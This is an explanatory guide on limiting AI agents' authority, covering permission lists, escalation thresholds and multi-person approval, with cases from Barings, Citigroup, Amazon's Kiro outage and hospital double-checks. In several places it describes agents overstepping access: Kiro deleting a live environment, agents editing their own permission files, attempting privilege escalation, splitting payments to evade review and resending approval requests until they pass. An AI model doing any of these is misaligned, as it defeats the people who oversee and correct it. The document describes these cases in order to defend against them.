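Barings, a London bank, collapsed in February 1995 because one employee held two jobs that should have been split between people who could check each other. Nick Leeson ran its futures trading in Singapore and also the office there that settled the trades, which meant recording them and arranging the payments they required. From 1992 he hid losing trades in an account numbered 88888, which he kept out of most reports to London. The losses reached about £827 million, more than the bank's capital. Leeson later pleaded guilty to fraud charges in Singapore.

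The Board of Banking Supervision, attached to the Bank of England, investigated the collapse and published its findings in July 1995. The bank had not separated trading from settlement. An independent settlement manager would have had good reason to ask who owned an account that kept losing money, and would not have depended on Leeson for the answer. *Control and Mitigation* (2012), part of a bank supervisor's rulebook, warns more generally that conflicting duties without dual control may let people conceal losses.

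Managers in London could still have discovered the fraud, but they sent Leeson hundreds of millions of pounds to cover his positions without matching his repeated requests to customers' trades. Barings' internal auditors had warned in 1994 that Leeson could both start transactions and settle them, but management had not properly separated the two jobs by the time the bank failed. *Operational risk* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's international guidance for banks and their supervisors, now asks independent reviewers to make sure managers respond promptly to the problems the reviewers raise.

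Citibank had a similar weakness, although it did no harm that day. The employee who reconciled the accounts on 12 August was the checker who had released the payment the evening before. An honest employee with access to the bank's records could still find and report the error, but supervisors want someone else to do the reconciliation because a dishonest employee in the same position could have hidden a theft, as Leeson did.

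Barings and Citibank needed different remedies. Barings needed someone outside Leeson's control to settle the trades, and that person would not have needed unusual expertise. Citibank already had three people in separate roles and needed one of them to look at different evidence. Adding another trader under Leeson, or another Citibank reviewer with the same training, would have helped little.

In software, roles can look separate on an organisation chart even though one person controls them all. Suppose the invented office replaced its agent with two, one that adds suppliers and one that pays them. If the payments manager can edit the settings of both, the manager has the kind of control Leeson had and could instruct one agent to add a shell company and the other to pay it. To separate the roles, the office would have to give control of the two agents to different people.

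### Where the banking analogy breaks down

Payments are unusually easy to check because an invoice or instruction usually states the correct amount, payee and date. This is partly why banks can put so many payments through maker-checker. Many actions that people delegate to AI agents have no such document to check against. If an agent rewrites a contract or answers a complaint, the checker has to read the work and judge it, which takes longer and leaves more room for reasonable people to disagree.

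Reconciliation works because a payment leaves records in more than one place. The hypothetical office can compare its list of approved invoices with its bank statement, which the agent cannot alter. But an agent's own log may be the only record of which files it read or what it told a customer. The FDIC guide specifies that reconciliation should use independent sources of information, so a log that the agent can edit does not qualify.

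Bank payments can also be hard to reverse. Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, settles each payment immediately and irrevocably, so Citibank could not cancel its wires. It got money back because many recipients chose to return it, and because the others were established firms that a court could restrain. A fraudster with a shell company would probably have moved the money before 9 o'clock the next morning. Some automated actions leave no recipient who could return what was lost, as when a coding agent deleted a company's database and backups.

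Speed also makes reconciliation less useful. A bank that reconciles its records each morning can lose at most what its systems pay out overnight, but an AI agent may be able to take thousands of actions in that time. The hypothetical agent pays about 60 invoices a day only because about 60 arrive. If one evening someone sent it 2,000 false invoices for $4,900 each and it accepted them all, it could try to pay out $9.8 million before a clerk checked the bank statement.

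The maker and checker are only a small part of how a bank controls payments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes three lines of defence: the business unit that takes the risk, a separate risk department that challenges it, and independent reviewers who examine both. Outside supervisors also inspect the bank. A city accounts office can copy the two approvals, but it may have little more than an annual audit behind them, so the approvals could stop working without anyone noticing.

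These differences affect when a person should check the agent's work. The invented office can let the agent make small payments to established suppliers and review them the next morning, because a mistake will show up on the bank statement and the supplier will usually correct it. If the agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the mistake will not appear on any statement and the office cannot undo the disclosure, so a person needs to check such an email before the agent sends it.

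## Fixing a system's limits and setting escalation thresholds

The limits on an AI agent depend on one another, so the order in which an office sets them matters. A $1,000 payment limit protects little if the agent can also use a manager's account that has no limit, or edit the file that holds the figure. The office should start with a written list of what the agent may do. It should then give the agent its own identity, block everything not on the list, and keep the permission settings where the agent cannot change them. After that, the office can choose the thresholds for sending decisions to people.

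### Listing actions, resources and amounts

The list needs to be specific. "May use the payment system" would let the agent add a supplier as well as pay an invoice. In *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe how a large cloud provider limits more than 20 AI agents that help run its network. They set permissions at five levels, each narrower than the last.

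| Level | Example from Malik and colleagues | Equivalent in the invented office |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Must belong to a security group | May log in to the finance system |
| Tool | May use the network map but not the tool that reaches devices | May use the payments screen but not the payroll screen |
| Function | May look up a device but not change its configuration | May pay an invoice but not add a payee |
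| Parameter | May not enter a live system's name | Under $1,000, from the operating account only |
| Context | Only during an incident, and on at most ten devices | Only on working days, up to a daily total |

Malik and colleagues found that limiting which functions an agent could use was not enough. An agent allowed to look up devices, with no restriction on which ones, could map the whole network. Similarly, an agent allowed to read any supplier's record could copy the bank details of all the city's suppliers. The bottom two rows are the easiest to leave out, and most of the thresholds in the rest of this section belong in them.

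Once the finance director and the treasurer sign the list, it becomes the authorised baseline.

### Giving the agent its own identity

An agent that works through an employee's login can do whatever that employee can do, and the records show its actions as the employee's. In Malik and colleagues' system, each request identifies both the agent and the person it is working for, and the agent may do only what both are allowed to do. Suppose the invented office used this system. The payments manager may add payees but the agent's account may not, so the agent cannot add one even when working for the manager. If a clerk may release only payments under $500, the agent cannot pay an $800 invoice for that clerk. One drawback is that the person has to be logged in, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is a problem when something breaks after hours.

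In *Pegasus AI Studio*, Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for a service on which scientists run large computations. Their agents have no accounts of their own and act under the scientist's identity, so the computing centre can trace every job to a user, and an agent never has access that its user lacks. But the agent starts with all of the user's access, and the job records do not separate its submissions from the user's. The risk is tolerable for a scientist whose account reaches little beyond a few projects, but much larger for an engineer who can delete a live service.

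### Amazon's Kiro incident

The December 2025 outage involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro was a case of the second kind. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, had let Kiro change a live system, and that its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*).

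Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers did not require it. The software apparently did not enforce this rule on anyone with that engineer's permissions, so the agent did not have to bypass it.

Amazon disputed the report the next day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Amazon said the interruption affected only the service customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that Kiro requests authorisation by default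 and that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

The two sides disagree about blame but largely agree that the problem was that the agent had broader access than its task needed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but an engineer fixing a fault would probably have hesitated before deleting everything, and an agent may not. Kiro asks before acting by default, but users configure which actions it can take, so the default was no substitute for a narrower role.

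Amazon then introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack pointed out that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access for an agent. The second question matters more for automated authority, because if a peer approves an engineer's access and an agent inherits it, that one approval covers everything the agent does while the access lasts.

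### Refusing whatever is not on the list

Malik and colleagues' software refuses any request that no rule allows. They call this essential because their agents regularly tried to use tools that nobody had given them, apparently after the underlying models hallucinated having them. The alternative is a list of forbidden actions, which covers only what its authors thought of. Suppose an update to the invented office's payment software adds a button for issuing refunds. An agent that may do anything not forbidden can issue refunds that same day, while one that may do only what is listed can't until somebody decides that it should.

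Over eight months, Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorised changes to live systems. Their software detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all, and it wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. At about 450 agent operations a day, that is one or two mistaken refusals daily, which is a modest burden. However, the people who built the system reported these figures, which would not include any undetected attempts.

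The agents also had little opportunity to do damage, because they could not directly change the core platform or any network device. When an agent finds a fault there, it picks a repair from more than 60 fixed procedures that people have written and tested, and separate software carries it out. The invented office could similarly let the agent request a payment while ordinary software checks the payee, the amount and the account before sending the money.

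### Keeping the settings out of reach

Many agents read their permissions from an ordinary file, so an agent that can write files may be able to expand its own authority. Thareja and colleagues let agents edit freely inside the user's project folders but require them to ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. An unapproved change to the agent's configuration, or to the file of commands that runs when a session starts, could alter what the agent may do without asking. Agents must also ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands.

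Such a guard still depends on the user reading the request. Someone who approves a write to an unfamiliar file could be approving a change to the agent's limits. Keeping the limits in a file that the agent's account cannot write to is safer, because a careless approval then cannot change them.

Malik and colleagues keep their permission rules in a shared repository, where no change takes effect until a reviewer approves it. The team that runs each tool maintains its rules. When these teams took over from a central one, the median time for a change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8, which probably made people less tempted to go around the process. Malik and colleagues admit that this arrangement relies on every team knowing enough about security to write good rules.

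Malik and colleagues also bar agents from starting a multi-party approval, which their system requires for changes to live systems. They argue that an agent whose behaviour varies from one run to the next should never be able to authorise its own high-risk actions, however good its record. Starting a request does not authorise the action, because the people who receive it can refuse. But whoever starts the request usually chooses its wording and timing, and can resend it until somebody agrees.

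In the hypothetical office, the agent could flag an invoice from an unknown supplier, and a clerk would read it and write the request to add the payee. This is slower, and some of what the agent notices will wait until a clerk has time. The delay seems worthwhile for a few changes of scope each year, but it would be excessive for every payment of $1,000 or more, which the agent can reasonably add to a clerk's queue without a clerk writing the request.

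### What should trigger an escalation

A sum of money is the most familiar escalation threshold, but other kinds are sometimes more useful. The table compares five kinds, using invented figures for the accounts office.

| Kind of threshold | Example in the invented office | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A payment of $1,000 or more | A large error or theft in one payment | Many small payments, and actions with no price |
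| Irreversibility | Deleting records, or emailing bank details | Harm that nobody can undo, whatever it costs | Reversible mistakes that add up |
| Novelty | The first payment to a supplier, or to new bank details | A fake supplier or a diverted payment | Overcharging by an established supplier |
| Rate | More than 100 payments in an hour | A program stuck in a loop, or a flood of false invoices | A slow theft |
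| Running total | More than $2,500 to one supplier in a week | A large bill split into small ones | One bad payment that leaves the total low |

Every payment has an amount, which is easy to measure. Kiro's deletion had none, so no dollar limit would have sent it to a second person, but a rule about irreversible actions could have. For such a rule, somebody has to judge in advance what can be undone, and this depends on circumstances. Deleting a supplier's record, for example, is a serious loss if last night's backup doesn't work, but otherwise only a nuisance.

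A novelty threshold sends fewer payments to a person as the agent's suppliers become familiar, so a patient fraudster could send a few honest invoices before a false one. Treating a change of bank details as new closes part of this gap. Rate limits are the least discriminating of the five, since a busy day can trigger them as well as an attack, but they take effect within minutes. Malik and colleagues limit how often each agent can use each tool, mainly to stop an agent stuck calling a tool in an endless loop.

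### Amazon's review rules for retail systems

A threshold can also depend on which system an action touches. Amazon reportedly adopted such a threshold in March 2026, after outages on its shopping website that were unrelated to the Kiro incident. According to NDTV, which cited a Business Insider report on internal documents, an outage on 5 March lost Amazon 6.3 million orders after someone changed a live system without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure directly affects shoppers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change and had to record it in an approval tool. Fortune (2026) described another rule from the same week, under which senior engineers would sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

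Amazon and the press disagree about how far AI was to blame. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The reference was removed before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon maintained that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

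The denial contradicts the reported rule about senior sign-off. It may be compatible with the 90-day reset if the reset applied to all engineers, whether or not they used AI. Whatever Amazon did, a rule about 335 named systems is easier to enforce than a rule about AI assistance. Software can detect which system a change touches, but perhaps only the engineer knows whether an AI helped write it. A faulty change to the checkout page also does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

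### Capping the daily total

A limit on each payment does not cap the total paid out in a day. Suppose the invented office had kept its March limit of $1,000 but had taken over the bills of every other city department, so that 400 small invoices arrived each day. The agent could pay out just under $400,000 a day without a person reviewing any of it. The director and treasurer signed the limit on each payment, but nobody chose that daily total, which rose because the volume of work grew after they signed.

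The office can choose the figure by adding a daily cap. If the small invoices average $275, they total about $110,000 on a normal day. Suppose the busiest day of the past year reached $140,000. A cap of $150,000 would rarely interrupt honest work, and it would cut the most the agent could pay out in a day by more than half. If the agent also paid the genuine invoices on a normal day, someone submitting false ones could steal about $40,000. The office reconciles its bank statement every morning, so it might find the theft before the next day's cap became available.

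The payment software or the bank should keep the running count, because an agent that counts its own payments may miscount. When the count reaches the cap, the remaining invoices wait for a clerk, who may release that day's invoices after looking at them. This is an action approval. Raising the cap is a scope approval and is up to the director and the treasurer. If the software offers the clerk both choices on the same screen, a clerk will eventually raise the cap to clear a queue.

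### Hard and soft blocks at Citigroup

Citigroup's London trading arm had limits on single orders but no firm limit on their total, which allowed one mistake to disturb markets across Europe in May 2022. Two British regulators investigated and gave closely matching accounts in the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024).

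On the morning of 2 May, a public holiday in Britain, a trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had separate fields for the basket's value and the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and displayed minus 58 million. The trader had expected to see 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the screen showed the true value.

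A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five came from hard blocks and the rest from soft ones. Traders could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without reading the list, and the trader chose to override. The hard blocks still stopped the largest orders, and the trader clicked "OK" on a last window showing that about $196 billion remained.

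| Stage | Orders remaining | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| After the hard blocks on single orders | 291 | $196 billion |
| After the trading system rejected seven orders | 284 | $189 billion |
| After the trading system suspended others as they ran | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One index of European shares had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the order starting to trade. The firm lost $48 million, and the regulators later fined it a total of about £62 million.

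Hard blocks stopped more than half the basket, but they applied to each order separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. Under the dollar limit alone, 349 orders just below $2 billion each could have totalled almost $700 billion. The invented office has the same gap, since its $1,000 limit allows $400,000 a day. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on a basket's total since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, but the firm had never extended it to London. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, that block would have cancelled the entire basket.

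London did have a soft block on the total, at $100 million. It was triggered, but it could not calculate the total without price data, so its warning showed only that the figure "cannot be found", and it appeared at the bottom of the list of 711. When a system cannot check an order against a limit, it should stop the order, for the same reason that it should refuse a request outside an agent's permissions. If the invented office's software loses its running count, the agent should stop paying until somebody restores the count.

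A soft block suits a payment that is unusual but might be right, and a hard block suits one that nobody could sensibly intend. In London, a block on any basket above $4 billion would probably have stopped very little legitimate business. But $4 billion is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so the block would still have let a $3 billion mistake through to the soft warnings. Within two weeks, Citigroup added this block in London and cut the limit on single orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

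A limit is a hard block only for people or systems that can't override it. The invented office's $1,000 limit is a hard block for the agent, but a clerk can release a larger payment. The London warnings were soft because the trader who had made the mistake could dismiss them. If someone other than the trader had needed to release any order above $100 million, the same threshold would have been a hard block for the trader, and a second person would have looked at the order.

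An escalation also needs to reach somebody who will act on it. As the orders entered the trading system, the software raised 284 alerts about their size. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave. The team covering for it passed none of them on, and at one point searched newswires to find out why the market had fallen. Another team's software filtered out most of the alerts it received, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The alerts would have been more useful if the system had held the orders until somebody responded.

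### Splitting a large sum into small ones

A daily cap catches many payments made on one day, but not payments spread over a week. US law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Banks must report cash deposits and withdrawals of more than $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report break their cash into smaller sums, which is called structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, explains that structuring is illegal "in any manner", including across several banks and several days, even if the total never passes $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. The regulation, eCFR's *Structured transactions*, also covers attempting to structure and helping someone else do it.

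The offence of structuring depends on the person's purpose. The manual gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume that this is structuring, but it may need to look into the customer's history and the nature of the deposits. The law uses a fixed amount to trigger reports, but people must judge whether somebody has deliberately stayed below it.

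Purpose is a poor test for an AI agent. A supplier might send three $900 invoices because it made three deliveries, or because it knows that a clerk reviews anything of $1,000 or more. An agent might also split a $2,700 bill if smaller payments go through faster, even if nobody intended to avoid review. The invented office can ignore motive at first and look only at the effect. A weekly limit of $2,500 per supplier would send the third invoice to a clerk in all of these cases, and the clerk could then ask why there were three. Some of the signs in the manual would help too. According to the manual, money orders from a structured sum are often numbered in sequence, and consecutive invoice numbers on the same date are worth checking in a similar way.

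Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reports that lawmakers wanted to raise the $10,000 cash-reporting threshold, which dates from 1970, to ease the burden on banks. Prices have risen several-fold since then, so the threshold now captures far more ordinary transactions. A limit on an agent becomes tighter in the same way if nobody revises it, and staff then have a fair argument for raising it.

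### Limits that rise a little at a time

Suppose the payments manager in the invented office may adjust the agent's limit to keep up with prices, but must refer any rise of more than 25% to the director and the treasurer. The manager raises the $1,000 limit by 20% every month for a year.

| Rise | New limit | Increase over the previous limit | Increase over the March baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,200 | 20% | 20% |
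| Second | $1,440 | 20% | 44% |
| Third | $1,728 | 20% | 73% |
| Sixth | $2,986 | 20% | 199% |
| Twelfth | $8,916 | 20% | 792% |

Twelve successive 20% rises increase the limit about 8.9-fold without firing the 25% trigger, because the trigger measures each rise from the previous limit. A 50% trigger measured from the March baseline fires at the third rise.

The Nunn-McCurdy Act, which makes the US military report large cost overruns to Congress, measures them against both a programme's current baseline and its original one. A weapons programme has a "significant" breach if its cost per unit rises at least 15% above the current baseline or at least 30% above the original, and a "critical" breach if it rises at least 25% or 50% respectively (Congressional Research Service, 2011). Congress added the original baseline to the test in the defence act for the 2006 financial year. According to the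 Department of Defense, this was to stop programmes from adopting a new baseline shortly before they reached the 15% mark. GAO, Congress's auditing office, had warned that comparing costs only with the latest baseline could obscure how programmes were performing over time.

The invented office could adopt both tests, because a single jump from $1,000 to $1,300 would meet only the 25% test and a series of small rises would meet only the 50% test. The office must also decide whether an approval resets the baseline. If the director and the treasurer approve the third rise and make $1,728 the new baseline, the 50% trigger next fires at the sixth rise, then at the ninth and the twelfth. They would make four decisions in the year, each on an increase of about 73%, and might never see that the limit had grown almost ninefold. Each request should therefore also show the limit on the original March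 page.

A trigger works only if the software enforces it. Traders at Citigroup changed one limit in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. The software accepted a new figure from anyone on the desk. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 31 of those changes raised the limit, and the traders did not know they needed approval.

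Large increases can also outlast the reason for them. One of the controls that suspended orders on 2 May 2022 was set to act when a share's price had moved by 15% since the order arrived. Citigroup staff had raised the figure from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The Financial Conduct Authority found that a 5% setting would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold. The firm returned the control to 5% four days after the error. Tripling the figure would have met either test in the invented office, and key-holders might well have approved it during the panic of March 2020. An end date would have returned the decision to them once markets had calmed.

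## Choosing how many keys to require and who holds them

When a decision crosses the threshold for human approval, the office has to settle how many people must agree and who they should be. An extra key-holder may add less protection than simple arithmetic predicts. The arithmetic holds only if people make their mistakes independently, and experiments and hospital studies suggest that they often do not.

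### What a second checker adds

Suppose each checker catches 70% of faulty requests. The figure is only for illustration, and a study by Anthropic found a low catch rate among people reviewing an AI agent's actions. The first checker misses 30% of the faults. If the second errs independently, they miss 30% of those, so 9% get past both and the pair catches 91%. A third checker raises this to 97.3%. For n checkers who each catch a share d, the share that at least one of them catches is:

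1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the same figures and warns that people doing the same check are rarely independent. For example, Citibank's three reviewers shared the same misunderstanding.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses are shared, meaning that every other checker would miss them too. Then 15% of faults get past both checkers for a common reason. Each checker also misses another 15% through lapses of their own, and these lapses coincide on 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%, of faults. In total about 17% get through, so the pair catches about 83%. If b is the shared fraction of misses, the formula becomes:

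1 − [b(1 − d) + ((1 − b)(1 − d))ⁿ]

A third checker now adds only two percentage points, and no number of such checkers can catch more than 85%, because they all miss the same 15%. Two checkers who share only a quarter of their misses catch about 87%. Replacing one key-holder with somebody who thinks differently can therefore be better than adding several more like the existing ones.

### Comparing m-of-n rules

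In these examples, a single objection was enough to stop a request. A 2-of-3 rule is looser because any two of three named key-holders can approve a request even if the third refuses. One absence therefore doesn't block a request, but a bad request is more likely to be approved. The table assumes that each key-holder wrongly approves 10% of bad requests and is reachable 90% of the time.

| Rule | Bad requests passed if errors are independent | Chance of reaching enough key-holders | Bad requests passed if half of errors are shared |
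|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 1% | 81% | About 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 97.2% | About 6% |
| 3-of-5 | About 0.9% | 99.1% | About 5% |

Under the 2-of-3 rule, there are three ways for exactly two people to approve a bad request, each with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, which makes 2.7%. All three approve it 0.1% of the time, for a total of 2.8%. In general, if p is the chance that one person approves, the chance that at least m of n approve is the sum, for every k from m to n, of:

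C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The same formula gives the chance of reaching enough people if p is the chance of reaching each one.

The 3-of-5 rule looks best in both middle columns, but it needs five competent people and at least three reviews of every request. Its advantage in stopping bad requests nearly disappears in the last column, where shared errors account for most of the bad requests that get through. The figures for reaching people also assume that each keyholder's availability is independent of the others', which is false if the finance director and the treasurer attend the same budget hearing.

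Under an m-of-n rule, a fraudster who controls m − 1 keys still cannot get a request approved, and the office can still approve requests with n − m keyholders absent. A 2-of-3 rule tolerates one stolen key or one absence, and a 3-of-5 rule tolerates two of either. But the 3-of-5 rule also gives a dishonest requester more combinations of accomplices to choose from, with ten trios instead of three pairs.

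A requester who can keep asking different approvers may not need an accomplice. Suppose a city lets any two of its 20 managers approve a change, and each wrongly approves 10% of bad requests. If the requester may keep asking until two agree, about 61% of bad requests will pass. Resubmitting a request has a similar effect. Two fixed key-holders who judge the request afresh each time pass 1% of bad requests at the first attempt, but about 10% within ten attempts.

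A short list of named key-holders limits this, and so does a lasting record of refusals. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes a technical format for such approvals. It is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no formal standing there. Under the draft, approvers sign a refusal just as they sign an approval, and a refusal can never become an approval. The office still has to decide whether one refusal is final. If it is, and software chooses which two of the three key-holders to ask, a 2-of-3 rule passes only 1% of bad requests. But one overcautious person could then block a good change, so the office might allow an appeal to all three, with the refusal attached.

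A 2-of-3 rule would suit scope changes in the invented office, because the few requests each year can wait a day for a second person. Suspending the agent should need only one key-holder. If the agent starts paying false invoices at 5 p.m., the office should not have to wait for the treasurer to come out of a meeting.

### Whether people check less when they have a partner

A pair can also fall short of the formula because each person puts in less effort when somebody else is doing the same job. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it tends to be stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what.

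Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant. Each person did two tasks alone and also monitored an automated controller, whose decisions they could check by opening the raw readings. The researchers told one group that a partner was monitoring the same controller and that only the team's result would count. Out of 144 decisions, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. If both partners had checked 112 decisions, chosen independently, they would have covered about 137.

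The controller never failed in that experiment, so the experiment measured effort, not how many failures people caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments that included failures, in which people again did several tasks at once. People who had a partner and expected no individual feedback each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and a pair together did no better than one person. People who had a partner but expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. Expecting the feedback was enough, since it was due only after the experiment.

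In 2024, Cymek tested people who worked one after the other on a single task. They searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in 32 of them, and had to ignore the similar letter F. In the first experiment, where the analysis covered 60 people, the person who checked second could not see the first person's marks. Neither the first nor the second inspectors loafed. People working alone found about 40% of the targets. Pairs found about 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent checkers who each perform at the solo rate. Pairs also raised more false alarms, though these were rare.

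In the second experiment, which analysed 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a partner but actually came from a script. The script marked every target correctly for the first three quarters of the images and then marked nothing. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but they were not significantly quicker than people working alone. In the last quarter, pairs found 67% of the targets and people working alone found 36%. Pairs therefore beat individuals whether or not the second person could see the first person's marks.

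None of the 2024 participants was really connected to a partner. Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining results, so the experiment leaves out the conversation and deference between real colleagues. The script also never marked a harmless spot as a target, so the experiment does not show whether second inspectors would have accepted a false mark. It does show how they handled targets the first inspector had missed. In the last quarter, they found almost as many of these as people working alone.

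Cymek suggests that people may have loafed less in the 2024 study because they had no other task. A finance director approves requests between meetings and emails, so the 2016 and 2018 results are probably the better guide to how approvers behave in an office.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, yet the evidence that this reduces errors is weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 relevant studies, only three of them good quality. One of the three linked double-checking with fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the policy. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018), in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, cite an older comparison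 that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. The researchers who ran it doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

The results are probably weak partly because the second nurse seldom checks independently. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The hospital required double-checks for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 of them, or 1%, received an independent one. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the answer. The required double-checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. When nurses voluntarily double-checked a dose, the odds of an error were about 29% lower. They may have chosen the doses that worried them and checked them more carefully, but an observational study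 cannot establish that.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, describes checks done largely to satisfy a two-signature rule. One nurse thought it pointless to repeat the whole process for an unchanged dose: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses also skip or weaken checks because of interruptions, time pressure or the lack of a second nurse. They recommend requiring double-checks only in higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them. The same advice applies to a 2-of-2 rule, under which the office can't reach both people about one time in five.

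*Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised simulation with 82 nurses, tested double checking in which the two checks really were separate. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the planted errors, and pairs caught 77.7%. If their misses had been independent, the pairs would have caught about 89%. The formula for shared errors gives the observed result if nurses have about 60% of their misses in common, although loafing probably caused part of the shortfall.

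Only experienced nurses benefited from checking in pairs, detecting 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% alone. Nurses with less than five years' experience detected 67.0% in pairs and 73.0% alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These early-career nurses also caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Double-checking added about five minutes per set of medicines.

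How much a second checker catches also depends on the type of error and what the checker is prompted to verify. *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, from the patient-safety organisation ECRI, lists a 2018 simulation in which double-checks caught every wrong vial and single checks caught 54%. For dosing errors, the rates were 33% and 9%, a difference that NursingCenter (2019) reports was not significant. Anyone who reads the label can spot a wrong vial, but finding a wrong dose means redoing the calculation. In another simulation that ECRI lists, second nurses with a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, compared with 80% when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity. Approvers are similarly likely to catch more if the approval form includes the question "Does this let the agent both create a payee and pay it?" instead of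 just "Approve?"

### Sagan's argument against adding more guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding people can make a system less safe. After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce.

Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, explains Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can make a system less safe. A single cause may defeat every safeguard at once, people may leave the checking to one another, and a system that seems safer may encourage people to take more risks. The third is a particular danger with automated authority, because a director who knows that two people sign every change may give the agent a $50,000 limit that he or she would never have approved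 alone. Norman adds that dedicated workers defeat safeguards that get in the way of their jobs, for example by propping open locked doors. A key-holder who leaves a password with an assistant before going on holiday defeats a multi-key rule in much the same way.

Sagan illustrated the second reason with a model in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. He instead multiplied every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each guard added. The table gives the whole group's effectiveness under each assumption.

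| Guards | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn pointed out that no public data showed which curve was right, and proposed collecting some from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms with a computer simulation. Because the simulation was built from Sagan's hypotheses, it can show that they are coherent, but not how strongly they operate in a real workplace.

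A second guard helps under all three assumptions, and a third makes things only slightly worse even in Sagan's model. The argument is therefore strong against routinely collecting five or six signatures, but much weaker against requiring two.

### Choosing the key-holders

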